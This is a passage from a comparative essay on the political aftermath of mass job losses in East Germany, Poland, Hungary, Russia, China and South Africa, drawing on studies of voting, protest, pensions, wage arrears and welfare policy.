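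The argument is good, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the firms sold to their managers were small, and selling a workshop causes less anger than selling a steelworks, whoever buys it. The PDS vote in towns that later had more sales had also changed differently from the vote elsewhere across the three elections of 1990, before the Treuhand had sold much, and these differences were close in size to the effect itself. They disappear when Hager and colleagues control for local industry and history, while the 1994 result remains.

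Kellermann's comparison of municipalities in elections from 1994 to 2021 does link job losses to votes. For every ten Treuhand jobs lost per hundred residents, the far left's vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher and the far right's about 0.4 points lower. She compares levels of support between places, while Hager and colleagues track changes within them, which is the safer way to identify a cause. Neither study provides evidence that Treuhand job losses drove voters to the far right.

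### The AfD in Saxony-Anhalt

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), founded in 2013, is a far-right party that campaigns mainly against immigration. Its politicians often bring up the Treuhand. On 6 September 2026 it won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state of about 2.1 million people, more than double its 2021 share. The conservative Christian Democrats, who had governed the state, fell to 17.2 per cent. The AfD won 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports that on 8 December the state parliament elected the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as premier in a secret ballot, with at least five votes from other parties. He is the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War.

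In openDemocracy's *Germany's far-right surge is not just about the East*, the economist Patrick Kaczmarczyk connects the far-right vote with the job losses of the 1990s. Typical full-time pay in Saxony-Anhalt is more than €650 a month below the national figure, and the chemical and car industries are shedding jobs again. He argues that people who remember the last collapse expect another transformation to leave them worse off. Survey evidence partly supports him. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of AfD supporters feared being unable to pay their bills, compared with 70 per cent of all respondents. But these fears may partly result from supporting a party that talks constantly about decline. Unemployment in the state was also only 8.2 per cent, about half the East German rate in 1994, when the far right had negligible support.

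Immigration has been the voters' main concern for over a decade, according to Chatham House's *The AfD’s victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany* (2026), although foreigners make up only about 8 per cent of Saxony-Anhalt's population, against 15 per cent nationally. As in Britain and Sweden, hostility to immigration matters a great deal to these voters, but the number of immigrants living nearby explains little of it.

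Identity may connect the two explanations. The political scientists Noah Schulz and Conrad Ziller analysed surveys from 1991 to 2023 that asked East Germans whether reunification had brought them more advantages than disadvantages. In 1991 the critics were mostly on the left and complained about inequality. By 2023, according to AlphaGalileo's summary of the study, *Criticism of German Reunification Has Shifted Politically*, the critics were mostly on the right, and their criticism was associated with opposition to immigration. Right-wing criticism was already growing around 2000, so the AfD took over a grievance that predated it. Overall, though, East Germans view reunification more favourably than they did in 1991.

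The age of the AfD's voters is the strongest reason to doubt a direct link between the Treuhand and support for the party. Someone who lost a factory job at 35 in 1991 was 70 in 2026, and the AfD came first in every group except older voters and civil servants. It made some of its largest gains among young men, who were born after the Treuhand closed. The party has also grown quickly in western Germany, where the Treuhand did not operate.

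An indirect link is more plausible. The displaced workers were less attached to any party, and some of them may have passed this weak attachment on to their children. Many young and qualified people left, and Saxony-Anhalt has lost about a quarter of its population since 1990, as well as many schools and bus routes. A new party can win votes more easily in a region where few people feel loyal to an existing one. Early estimates suggest that the AfD gained 157,000 votes from people who had not voted in 2021, almost twice as many as it took from the Christian Democrats. But no study has yet tracked how the children of displaced workers vote, and four in ten AfD voters said they had chosen the party because of Siegmund, a popular campaigner with a large social media following.

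The German state absorbed the mass job losses of the 1990s, and the party upheaval in Saxony-Anhalt came more than thirty years later. That upheaval is severe, since Saxony-Anhalt's domestic intelligence service classifies the AfD's branch there as right-wing extremist. But Siegmund took office under the existing rules. He needs votes from other parties to pass any law, and the courts can overturn what his government does.

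## Poland, Hungary and Russia in the 1990s: the same shock under strong and weak states

East Germans who lost their jobs were citizens of a rich country that could pay for their pensions and retraining, but Poles, Hungarians and Russians had to rely on their own, poorer states. The three governments abandoned central planning within a few years of each other, and factories in all three countries lost their guaranteed orders, most of their subsidies and much of their trade within the Soviet bloc. However, the Polish and Hungarian states went on collecting taxes and paying benefits, while the Russian state often failed at both, so comparing the three is a rough test of how much state capacity matters.

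| | Poland | Hungary | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | 18% (1989–91) | 18% (1989–93) | over 40% (1989–98) |
| Fall in employment over the decade's worst years | about 15% | about 25% | about 15% |
| Unemployment rate in 1993 | 16% | 12% | 6% |

By the definitions used here, Hungary had a mass shock, and Poland and Russia had shocks well above the threshold for a large one. In Hungary employment fell faster than output, while in Russia output fell nearly three times as much as employment, so millions of Russians kept jobs in factories that had little for them to do.

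The countries differed in more than the strength of their states. Russia's slump was much deeper, only partly because of the state's own failures. Russia also had far more towns that depended on a single plant, and Western governments cancelled about half of what Poland owed them.

### Retiring at fifty-five

In February 1990, a month after Poland freed most prices, only 0.8 per cent of its labour force had registered as unemployed. Yet two-thirds of public-sector employees surveyed thought they were in great danger of losing their jobs, and 65 per cent of those who felt threatened that year said they would strike to keep them. Many observers expected riots like those that austerity had set off in Latin America.

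Mass job losses did not lead to riots in Poland or Hungary. The political scientist Pieter Vanhuysse argues in *Divide and pacify* (2003) that the two governments prevented them by splitting up the workers most likely to protest. A steelworker who expects to lose her job threatens the government because she has a union, a plant she can shut down, and hundreds of colleagues with the same problem. If she retires on a pension at 54, she sees those colleagues less often and has no plant to shut down. She can also add to her pension with informal work, so a day spent protesting costs her money. A colleague who goes onto unemployment benefit instead competes with her for the same welfare budget. The remaining workers are fewer and have less reason to fight for those who left.

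The plan only works if workers prefer a pension to unemployment benefit. In Poland in 1991, the average old-age pension was 76 per cent of the average wage, while unemployment benefit in the first year was 53 per cent. By 1995 the gap had widened, with pensions at 73 per cent and unemployment benefit at 45 per cent. The gap in Hungary was smaller but also grew.

Both parliaments made early retirement easier just as the layoffs began. From 1991, Poles who lost their jobs could retire early on a full pension after 40 years of work for men and 35 for women. A Hungarian law of the same year let workers facing unemployment retire up to five years early if their employer paid for it. Those with 20 years of service who had been out of work for six months could retire up to three years early at the expense of the unemployment fund. Vanhuysse compares the results with the Czech Republic, which did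 not take this route:

| Change between 1989 and 1996 | Poland | Hungary | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age pensioners | +1,049,000 (46%) | +261,000 (20%) | +93,000 (5%) |
| Disability pensioners | +475,000 (22%) | +278,000 (49%) | +55,000 (11%) |
| Pensioners per 100 contributors | 39 to 61 | 51 to 84 | 54 to 60 |

In Poland, the number of pensioners grew by about 934,000 more than the number of people over 60, and in Hungary by 506,000 more. Half of Poland's extra pensioners retired in 1991 alone. Both figures are rough. The Hungarian one is too high because women there could retire at 55, and the Polish one leaves out farmers, who had their own scheme and also retired in large numbers. But the number of people over 60 barely changed in Hungary, and Hungarians' health can hardly have worsened fast enough to explain a 50% rise in disability pensioners. By 1994 the average Hungarian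 man was retiring at 54, six years before the official age.

### How quiet was Poland?

Ekiert and Kubik (1999), in *Rebellious Civil Society*, describe a very different Poland, where protest was common and intense and helped shape the new democracy. Their research teams recorded every protest that a set of national newspapers reported between 1989 and 1993, and found 1,476 in Poland and 699 in Hungary. The total number of protest days in Poland rose from 1,684 in 1990 to 4,382 in 1993.

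The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ekiert and Kubik count protests while Vanhuysse counts the people who took part and the working days lost. In 1993 Poland had about 3,000 strikes for every ten million people of working age, compared with 550 in Denmark, but most of the Polish strikes must have been small. Fewer than 1 per cent of working-age Poles went on strike in 1990 or 1991, and 3 per cent did in 1992. Between 1990 and 1995 Poland lost an average of 28 working days a year per thousand people of working age, about the same as Denmark or the United States and much less than Sweden, which lost 47, or Peru, which lost 184 in its first decade of democracy. Only 8 per cent of the Polish protests involved violence, and one person died in five years.

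Hungary, with about a quarter of Poland's population, had more protests per head. But 40 per cent of them were open letters or public statements. The most disruptive one, a blockade by taxi drivers in October 1990, was about the price of petrol.

Vanhuysse is right that Poland was calm by the standards of countries in similar trouble. It is harder to say whether the pensions made it calm. The largest wave of early retirement came in 1991, and strikes peaked the year after, at 94 lost days per thousand people. He points out that protesters' mix of methods became milder, with strikes falling from 40 to 14 per cent of the methods used while threats to strike became more common. But total protest grew so much that there may have been more disruption in 1993 than in 1990.

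The Czech Republic had the fewest strikes of the three countries, even though it had no pension boom. Its governments kept unemployment at around 3 per cent by subsidising large firms, postponing a tough bankruptcy law and spending heavily on job placement and subsidised work. Vanhuysse regards this as another way of buying peace, though the prime minister, Václav Klaus, resigned in 1997 amid a party finance scandal and the failure of several banks. The Czech case suggests that keeping a job calms people at least as well as a pension.

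Vanhuysse also has little direct evidence that ministers meant to divide the workers. Other researchers describe the pension boom as an unplanned result of hurried decisions by inexperienced officials. He replies that governments reviewed the cost every year and still went on relaxing the rules. Election dates could explain that just as well, and he mentions that Polish politicians increased pensions shortly before the 1990 presidential and 1991 parliamentary elections. Early retirement probably made the strikes smaller, whatever the ministers intended, but three countries are too few to show by how much.

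Angry voters could also remove their governments peacefully. Former communists won the Polish election of 1993 and the Hungarian one of 1994. They continued the market reforms, and Hungary's socialists brought in a harsh austerity package in 1995. Strikes increased that year, but the package spared pensioners.

### Russia: jobs without wages

Russian managers dismissed relatively few people. They sent some workers home on unpaid leave and stopped paying many of the others on time. These *wage arrears* became substantial in 1993. *How Late to Pay?* (Earle and Sabirianova, 2002) tracked them with an annual household survey matched to data on employers. About 40 per cent of workers said in 1994 and 1995 that their employer owed them wages, and about 60 per cent said so in 1996. By then employers owed the average affected worker more than three months' pay. At the start of 1998, about 66,000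 firms owed their workers a total of some $8 billion.

If a worker who had last been paid for June received one month's wages at the end of October, both sides counted the money as her July pay, and her employer still owed her three months. The debt carried no interest and prices were rising quickly, so each month of delay reduced the real value of her pay. Managers often agreed to raise wages and then did not pay them. Between September 1994 and September 1996 the average wage on paper rose by 235 per cent, while its value after inflation fell by 21 per cent.

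Firms in decline paid wages late more often, but Earle and Sabirianova find only a moderate link between late pay and firms' financial health. The problem was worst at old, large and state-owned firms. Managers had learned under communism to expect bailouts, and few people checked whether they were taking company money for themselves.

The workers' decision to stay is more puzzling. Those who left had little chance of collecting their unpaid wages, which gave them a reason not to quit. Many also depended on the firm for housing or medical care, and grew some of their own food. Where most local employers paid late, workers also had little to gain by changing jobs. Earle and Sabirianova found that unpaid workers were less likely to leave in areas where late payment was widespread, so each firm that stopped paying reduced the risk that nearby firms would lose workers by doing the same. *Community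 Norms and Organizational Practices* (Earle, Spicer and Sabirianova Peter, 2004) describes how late payment came to seem legitimate.

A stronger Russian state could have stopped firms from leaving workers unpaid. In Poland or Hungary, a firm that could not pay its workers faced bankruptcy, and its workers could claim unemployment benefit. Russian courts rarely enforced wage contracts, and the state itself often paid late. In the last quarter of 1993 the finance ministry withheld 20 per cent of every item in the federal budget, which left teachers, doctors and defence workers waiting for their pay. The law promised unemployment benefit that started at 75 per cent of former pay, but inflation soon made it almost worthless, and most unemployed people never registered. By 1996 the state was also months behind with pensions, so early retirement could not have worked as it did in Poland. Unemployment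 rose gradually to about 13 per cent by 1998, without the sudden jump seen in the other two countries.

### Deaths in the factory towns

Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to less than 58 in 1994. Few other countries have seen such a fall in peacetime. In Hungary men's life expectancy fell much less, and in Poland it was rising again by 1994. Most of the extra deaths in Russia were among people of working age, especially men, and many were from heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents and violence.

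The effect of economic collapse is difficult to separate from that of drinking. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had saved many lives in the late 1980s, and deaths would have risen when it ended and vodka became cheap, even without a slump. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared towns that had been through the same national events but where the state had sold its industry at different speeds. Each town had one dominant factory, which employed at least 7.5 per cent of the residents. In ten of them the state had sold at least 90 per cent of its shares within two years, and in ten similar towns matched with these it had sold less than half. The death rate among working-age men was a little over a tenth higher in the towns with rapid sales.

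That is a sizeable difference, but it is much smaller than the national rise in deaths, so fast privatisation can explain only part of that rise. The difference also does not isolate the effect of unemployment. According to *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns*, these factories often provided the town's housing and health care, so a town could lose its clinic along with its wages.

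### Nobody to blame

At the worst point, wage arrears in Russia affected about 70 per cent of the workforce, yet protest was limited. In *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003), the political scientist Debra Javeline attributes this to the difficulty of working out who was responsible. With some justification, managers could blame customers for not paying them, local officials could blame Moscow for not sending the money, and ministers in Moscow could blame firms for not paying their taxes.

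In 1998, at the height of the crisis, Javeline surveyed 2,026 adults across Russia. The more specifically people could say who was to blame, the more likely they were to protest. Those with only a vague idea were less likely to act on their own, but leaders could mobilize them by naming a culprit. Because this was a single survey, the causation could partly run the other way, since people may become surer of who is to blame after hearing speeches at a demonstration.

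In May 1998 coal miners blocked railway lines across Russia, and some camped for months outside the government building in Moscow, demanding President Boris Yeltsin's resignation. Coal still depended on state subsidies, so miners had a clearer target for their anger than workers whose factories had run out of customers. Russia had no equivalent of the single agency that made the decisions in East Germany and attracted most of the anger there.

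### Job loss and the end of Russian democracy

Russia had a regime breakdown in 1993, too early for wage arrears to have caused it. Yeltsin and the parliament had argued for more than a year over economic reform and over which of them was in charge, which the Soviet-era constitution left unclear. On 21 September Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, which he had no legal power to do. The deputies voted to remove him, and on 3 October their armed supporters attacked the Moscow mayor's office and the main television centre. The next day army tanks shelled the parliament building. About 150 people died, by the official count. In December voters approved a new constitution that gave the president much greater powers.

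Unemployment was about 6 per cent at the time, and wage arrears were only beginning to grow. In a referendum that April, 53 per cent of voters had approved of Yeltsin's economic policy. The economic collapse did contribute, because inflation and falling living standards gave his opponents in parliament their main argument. But this was a fight between politicians, and workers did not join either side in large numbers. Hardship had a clearer effect on the December parliamentary election, in which Vladimir Zhirinovsky's ultranationalists won the largest share of the party-list vote, 23 per cent.

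Unpaid workers did not vote Yeltsin out either. He beat the communist candidate in the 1996 presidential election, when about half of workers were owed wages, according to *Wage arrears and economic voting in Russia* (2006).

The connection with Vladimir Putin's rule is stronger, though indirect. Paying off the arrears was an issue in his 2000 campaign, according to The Moscow Times. Rising oil prices and a cheaper rouble then revived the economy, and people began receiving their wages and pensions on time. Many Russians came to associate elections and a free press with the years when they went unpaid. Putin took control of national television, abolished the election of regional governors in 2004, and was still president in 2026.

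The experience of Russia's neighbours suggests this outcome was not inevitable. Ukraine had similar wage arrears, and its voters have since removed three sitting presidents. Belarus kept most of its state factories open and had few strikes, but Alexander Lukashenko had made himself a dictator by 1996. Unpaid wages made Russians readier to accept a strong ruler, but weak parties, weak courts and the powerful presidency created in 1993 mattered more.

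### The cost of early exit, and politics since

Between 1989 and 1992, pension spending rose from 7 to 15 per cent of GDP in Poland and from 9 to 11 per cent in Hungary. In 1996 Hungary had 84 pensioners per 100 contributors, compared with an average of about 38 in rich countries. Younger people bore much of the cost. Between 1990 and 1996 Hungarian pensions fell by 27 per cent per recipient after inflation, while child and family benefits fell by 43 per cent and social assistance by 48 per cent. Polish governments also covered about 90 per cent of the cost of farmers' pensions from general taxes.

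At the end of the decade, Poland and Hungary moved part of their pension systems into private accounts to reduce the state's costs in the long run. But contributions that went into the accounts could no longer pay for existing pensions, so governments had to borrow or raise taxes to fill the gap. Hungary took over the private accounts after 2010 and ended most forms of early retirement. Poland took over about half the money in its private accounts in 2014.

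Early exit from the workforce also kept people out of work for good. In 2010 Hungary still had one of the lowest employment rates in the European Union, and Viktor Orbán's nationalist party, Fidesz, promised a million new jobs in ten years. It won a two-thirds majority in parliament, which allowed Orbán to replace the constitution legally and weaken the courts and the independent media. The layoffs of the early 1990s don't fully explain this, because the previous socialist prime minister had admitted in a leaked speech to lying about the economy, and the financial crisis had just hit the country hard. Poland had lost fewer jobs and had grown steadily since 1992, yet the nationalist Law and Justice party governed it from 2015 to 2023 and also clashed with the courts. The party raised child benefits and reversed an increase in the retirement age, which was popular with families and older voters.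 It lost its majority in 2023, but its candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in 2025 and can veto legislation from Donald Tusk's government.

In April 2026 Orbán lost an election after sixteen years in power, and Péter Magyar became prime minister a month later, as Il Post reported in *Per Péter Magyar il difficile arriva adesso* (2026). His government is using its own constitutional majority to dismantle the system Orbán built, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026). By October it was pursuing former officials it accuses of corruption and abuse of power.

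## China, 1995 to 2005: layoffs at state firms in a one-party state

In China, unlike in Poland, Hungary and Russia, the Communist Party stayed in power. It let private firms grow alongside state firms, which kept adding workers until the mid-1990s. By then, private competition had caused many state firms to lose money, and the state banks were at risk because they kept lending to them. Over the next ten years, the party laid off tens of millions of workers, whom it had long called the masters of society.

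Nobody knows exactly how many workers lost their jobs. China Daily (2004), a state newspaper, reported 27.8 million layoffs at state firms alone over five years from 1998. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, in *The Liaoyang Strike and the Unmaking of Mao's Working Class*, cites estimates of 27 to 40 million since 1995 for state firms and collective firms, which local governments usually controlled. The political scientist Dorothy Solinger, in *The Precarity of Layoffs and State Compensation*, thinks the total may have passed 60 million. About 190 million people worked in Chinese cities in 1995, so Lee's range is between a seventh and a fifth of urban jobs, and Solinger's figure is nearly a third. Most Chinese workers were still farmers, and Lee's range is only about 4 to 6 per cent of the national workforce. For the cities, though, the layoffs were at least a large shock and possibly a mass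 one.

### Layoffs by quota

The estimates differ partly because many of the jobs had disappeared before anyone counted them. *Xiagang*, by the political scientist William Hurst, traces the losses region by region. In the three north-eastern provinces, heavy industry could not switch to the consumer goods that were in demand once the government freed part of the market in the 1980s. Perhaps millions of workers there had lost their jobs by the end of that decade. Managers hid this because officials avoided admitting that a socialist country had unemployed people. Job losses followed in the early 1990s in inland provinces along the upper Yangtze, where planners had put many factories in remote places to protect them in a war. Coal-mining provinces such as Shanxi were still hiring, and rich local governments around Shanghai kept weak firms going.

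In September 1997 the party's leader, Jiang Zemin, told its Fifteenth Congress that state firms should be "cutting workers to increase efficiency". The state would keep the large firms and let go of the small ones. Managers then received quotas for the share of staff to lay off, and some had to dismiss people they needed. Hurst concludes that most of the truly new layoffs after 1997 took place in cities with fairly healthy economies, such as Shanghai and Nanjing, while in the north-east the congress mainly revealed unemployment that already existed.

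Local officials often sold small firms to the people who ran them. At one machine-tool plant in Hubei province, workers received shares but had to pay to keep them, and those who could not pay lost them at auction to managers or better-off colleagues. By 2011 the plant was a commercial success with 40 per cent of its 1996 workforce. According to China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that monitored workers' rights, state firms across the country laid off six in ten of their workers between 1998 and 2004.

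State firms had also provided their workers with flats, medical care and pensions. Giles, Park and Cai surveyed five large cities at the end of 2001 for *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?* and found that health benefits had fallen sharply. Pensions were less secure because struggling firms could not pay them. In Shenyang, the largest city in the north-east, more than a quarter of retired workers had gone without pension money owed to them at some point between 1996 and 2000. But families kept their flats after a factory closed, because the government let urban workers buy them at well below the market price.

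### Xiagang, and why unemployment looked low

Most of the people who lost their jobs at state firms became *xiagang*, roughly "stepped down from one's post". Their firms stopped paying their wages but kept them on the books. Those who registered with a re-employment centre received a small living allowance, and the centre kept up their insurance contributions while they looked for work. Although they had no work, the official unemployment rate left them out, because it covered only urban residents registered as unemployed, and workers still tied to a firm did not qualify.

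A state-firm worker who retired early at 48 was not counted as unemployed, and a migrant who lost a factory job usually went back to the village. As a result, the government could report an unemployment rate of only 4.2 per cent at the end of 2004, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué on Labor and Social Security in 2004*.

*What is China's True Unemployment Rate?* (Giles, Park and Zhang, 2005) uses the international definition instead, which counts anyone who has no job, can work and is looking for work. It estimates that unemployment among permanent urban residents rose from 6.1 per cent in January 1996 to 11.1 per cent in September 2002. Among all urban residents, including migrants, it rose from 4.0 to 7.3 per cent. Even these rates leave out people who had stopped looking for work. Giles, Park and Cai found that the share of adults working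 or looking for work fell by 8 to 9 per cent in the five cities.

Some researchers estimated unemployment by adding all xiagang (laid-off) workers to the registered unemployed. Giles (2009) points out in *Economic Restructuring and Retirement in Urban China* that this method overcounts because many xiagang workers had informal jobs or had given up looking for work, and undercounts because many other jobless people had no official status.

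### Centres, pensions and the minimum livelihood guarantee

The re-employment centres were the government's first response to the layoffs. China Daily's *Promoting Re-employment* (2004), part of an official account of social security, says that local government, the firm and social insurance funds each paid a third of the cost. But the firms with the most workers to support could not pay their third. Solinger writes that many workers received nothing. Giles reports a 2002 survey of 66 cities in which only 28 per cent of those who described themselves as xiagang were getting benefits.

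The government said that 24 million people registered at the centres between 1998 and 2003 and that nearly 19 million of them found new work. Solinger estimates that less than 20 per cent were re-employed after the first few years. The official figure covers a longer period and very likely includes street trading and casual work, but that cannot explain a gap this wide. Giles's work histories suggest a rate between the two, with younger and better-educated people finding jobs fairly quickly and older workers staying out of work for years.

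Many older workers did better by retiring early. Firms retired women from age 45 and men from 50, on pensions that replaced a large part of their former pay and rose with prices. Retired workers could take another job and keep their full pension. Local pension funds could not cover the cost, so from 1998 the central government sent them rescue payments, which had reached tens of billions of yuan a year by 2003. Shenyang's arrears show that the money did not reach everyone in time, but Giles finds that the great majority of early retirees did get their pensions. Poland and Hungary did something similar, but China had waited until more of its state workers were old enough to retire.

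The *minimum livelihood guarantee*, or *dibao*, was for people with no other support. Each city sets a poverty line and pays any registered household whose income falls below it the difference. Shanghai introduced the scheme in 1993, and the central government ordered every city to adopt it by the autumn of 1999. The premier, Zhu Rongji, openly justified it as important for social stability and the reform of state firms, and Solinger calls it a tranquiliser.

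The number of people receiving dibao, the minimum living allowance, rose from 1.84 million in 1998 to almost 22 million in mid-2005, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers*. The average income line for eligibility was then 154 yuan a month, while the average urban worker had earned 1,335. Leng's *How China's 'dibao' social safety net is being used to silence dissent* cites a 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which found that only 20 to 30 per cent of entitled households received the benefit.

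### Liaoyang, March 2002

Xiagang workers and pensioners protested often. Police in Liaoning, the north-eastern province that includes Shenyang, recorded 9,559 "mass incidents" between 2000 and 2002, or about nine a day, with about ninety people in each. The national count rose from 8,700 in 1993 to 32,000 in 1999 and 58,000 in 2003. About half of the participants in 2003 were workers, including retired and laid-off workers.

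The best-known case took place in Liaoyang, an industrial city in the same province. The 3,000 employees of a metal-alloy factory had petitioned the city government for four years about unpaid wages and pensions and alleged corruption by managers. They marched in March 2002, after the factory went bankrupt, and workers from as many as twenty other plants joined them. Tens of thousands of people were on the streets for more than a week. Some carried a portrait of Mao. Their open letter insisted that they were not "anti-Party, antisocialism hooligans", but they demanded the removal of the head of the local legislature, a former mayor of the city.

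Officials hurried to pay most of the money owed, while courts sent two of the leaders to prison for four and seven years and local newspapers accused them of working with hostile foreigners. The party's anti-corruption commission in Beijing sent investigators, and some of the accused officials then lost their posts or were arrested. Lee concludes that, in general, workers who asked their own factory or city for money could expect tolerance and often a payment, while anyone who organised across factories or made political demands risked prison.

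Liaoyang was unusual because workers from several factories marched together. Most protests involved a single workplace, a pattern Lee calls *cellular activism*. Workers from one factory lived in the same housing blocks, which made it easy to gather, but they had less in common with workers elsewhere because each group had its own claim. A former party secretary in Liaoyang told Lee that some marchers wanted a monthly allowance of 180 yuan, others wanted a supplement to their pensions, and retired officials were angry that colleagues with different war records received twice as much.

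### Welfare payments for people who might cause trouble

Local officials also learned to pay people before they protested. Jennifer Pan tested this in *Buying Inertia* (2015) by sending requests for help with dibao to county government websites across China. In a randomly chosen group of counties, the message also hinted at collective protest. Those counties were about 30 per cent more likely to answer and about 50 per cent more likely to answer publicly.

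Pan also surveyed 100 neighbourhoods in four cities. Where the authorities had many *block captains*, residents who report on their neighbours, dibao recipients were more likely to be former prisoners and less likely to be disabled. In 36 cities, she collected announcements of extra benefits for dibao households, ranging from free light bulbs to a flat. Cities handed out more of these benefits just before the annual political meetings, when officials expect protests, than just after.

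The experiment is the strongest of these findings because the threat was assigned to counties at random, although it measured answers on a website rather than payments. The neighbourhood comparison could partly reflect other differences between places with many informants and places with few.

Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) argues that officials used dibao, China's minimum-income benefit, to monitor people they distrusted, since welfare visits let them look round people's homes. But its chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* finds that the payments may not reduce protest by these people on average, though they deter some specific activities. Another chapter, *Triggering Backlash*, finds more welfare protests in cities that direct more dibao to such people, and attributes this to resentment among others who were turned away. Most of Pan's data date from after 2007, so they cannot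 explain the outcome of the layoffs around 2000.

### Why the protests did not spread

Economic growth is the most popular explanation, but Giles finds that the private sector took on only a fraction of the displaced workers. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year or more, and by the end of 2004 urban private firms and self-employment provided 55 million jobs, nearly 6 million more than a year earlier. But the displaced workers were competing with more than 100 million migrants from the countryside. Protests also multiplied during the boom. Growth probably helped in less direct ways, by paying for the rescue of the pension funds and by giving the children of laid-off workers a better chance than their parents had.

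Repression helps explain why the protests never became a national movement, but it explains less well why so many of them ended quietly. *Labor protest in China* (2008), a review of Lee's book *Against the Law*, quotes her view that surveillance kept local protests from growing into organisations such as independent unions. The army had also killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, when it crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, so people knew what the party would do if it felt threatened. But Lee also argues that workers would have been divided even without repression, because the reforms had given them different interests.

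Relief did the most for people the state had already treated well. An early retiree who owned her flat had a steady income and something to lose, while a laid-off worker of 40 from a bankrupt factory might have had only a flat. Solinger estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of the urban population, counting dependants, fell into poverty. Giles puts the poverty rate at 5.1 per cent for 2002, but at nearly 17 per cent in five north-eastern cities that had exhausted their mines or oilfields. The constitutional order survived everywhere, but only some households kept a decent income, so China only partly absorbed the losses.

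The last explanation is that the central government had handed control of most state firms to cities and managers, so workers blamed them for missing wages and pensions. Beijing could then take credit for punishing a corrupt mayor, which helped the party because the layoff quotas had come from the centre. East Germans had blamed a national agency, the Treuhand, and unpaid Russians often had nobody to blame. Chinese workers could blame people nearby, so they protested often, but against officials and managers the party could sacrifice.

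No one has measured these explanations against each other. The tendency to blame local officials best explains the form the protests took, but it depended on the other factors. Blaming a mayor calms people only if someone above the mayor pays them, and the central government had the money to do so.

### A later test: the export slowdown

Chinese exports grew by an average of 18 per cent a year between 1992 and 2008. From 2013 to 2015 manufacturing exports grew by only 3.6 per cent a year, and some factory owners vanished without paying their workers. *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* (Campante, Chor and Li, 2023) uses this slowdown to study how the political system responds when growth slows.

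The study compared *prefectures*, the administrative level below the province, with the shift-share method from the American research, but used each prefecture's share of China's exports of each product instead of its share of an industry's workers. If a prefecture supplied 5 per cent of China's toy exports in 2010, and the toy trade among all other countries later fell by $1 billion, the method gives the prefecture a loss of $50 million. Because the method measures changes in trade that does not involve China, strikes in Chinese factories cannot have caused the losses it measures.

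The strikes came from a map kept by China Labour Bulletin, which recorded 5,156 labour protests between 2012 and 2015 from social media and news reports. About 60 per cent concerned unpaid wages. SCCEI's *How China’s Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, which summarises the published results, reports them for a prefecture whose exports fell by about $841 more per worker than another's:

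| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number of strikes | 16% more than the median |
| Spending on public security | up 2% |
| Social spending | up 1.7% |
| Chance that the party secretary is moved sideways | up 7.6 points, from an average of 16.3% |

The party secretary is the most powerful official in a prefecture, and a sideways move early in the job is in effect a demotion for a secretary who hopes for promotion. Secretaries were more likely to be moved this way if strikes had risen more in their prefecture than in others with similar export losses. Beijing seems to have made allowances for the export losses and punished secretaries who handled them poorly. Secretaries under 57, who still had careers to protect, increased spending on security and welfare the most. The 2019 version of *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* adds that prefectures with stronger finances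 relied more on social spending and less on the police.

These results support part of each explanation. Strikes rose where exports fell, so growth reduces unrest somewhat. Officials responded with both policing and money, but the extra spending was small. The transfers fit the argument about local blame best, because the central government does hold local officials responsible for unrest. However, the slowdown was far milder than the layoffs of the late 1990s, and comparing prefectures cannot show what would happen if the whole country lost jobs at once.

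Qiu (2025) finds that cities also respond to economic shocks by starting construction projects, which create jobs quickly but can waste money in the longer run. Local governments made little use of this tool during the layoffs of the 1990s, but the central government used it on a huge scale after the 2008 financial crisis, when its stimulus almost stopped layoffs at state firms.

### What the party keeps from view

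Taipei Times (2016) reported that the government ran proper unemployment surveys for about a decade without publishing the results. It now publishes a survey-based rate, but it hardly moves. CEIBS's *China’s unemployment rate is 5%* (2026) notes that the rate averaged 5.2 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, although the number of people drawing unemployment benefit had more than doubled. When youth unemployment passed 21 per cent in 2023, the government suspended the series, then resumed it months later with students excluded.

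Protests are even harder to measure. Chinese newspapers were not allowed to report the Liaoyang marches, and the police stopped publishing their yearly count of incidents soon after it reached 87,000 in 2005. Campante and colleagues checked the strike map against official records of labour disputes and found that the two rose together, but the map can only include protests that someone managed to post online. The outcome is known for about a third of the protests on the map, and among those, arrests outnumber settlements by more than three to one. That may be because people are more likely to report an arrest than a quiet payment.

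It is safe to conclude that the political system survived the layoffs, because the party could not have hidden a national strike wave or a split in its own leadership over them. The extent of hardship and local violence is much less certain. Later episodes will be harder to study because China Labour Bulletin, which tracked strikes and protests, closed in June 2025.

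## South Africa: a democracy with permanent mass unemployment

In the earlier cases, either new jobs appeared within a decade or two, or most of those who had lost their jobs reached pension age. Neither has happened in South Africa, where unemployment has been among the highest in the world for almost as long as the country has been a democracy.

South Africa's official unemployment rate was 33.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (SAnews, *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter*, 2026), nearly twice the peak in Finland's depression. It leaves out 4.6 million people who are available for work but have given up looking, or are looking but could not start yet. Including them raises the rate to 44.0 per cent. This broader measure is close to what South Africans used to call the expanded rate. Among people aged 15 to 34, the official rate is 47.3 per cent. About 40 per cent of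 working-age people have a job (16.8 million of some 42 million). TIPS, a South African research institute, puts the international figure at around 60 per cent.

South Africa's official unemployment rate has stayed above 20 per cent since the late 1990s and above 30 since late 2020. About three-quarters of the unemployed have been out of work for more than a year, and many have never had a job. This is not strictly an employment shock, because the jobs did not disappear within a few years.

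### Why there are so few jobs

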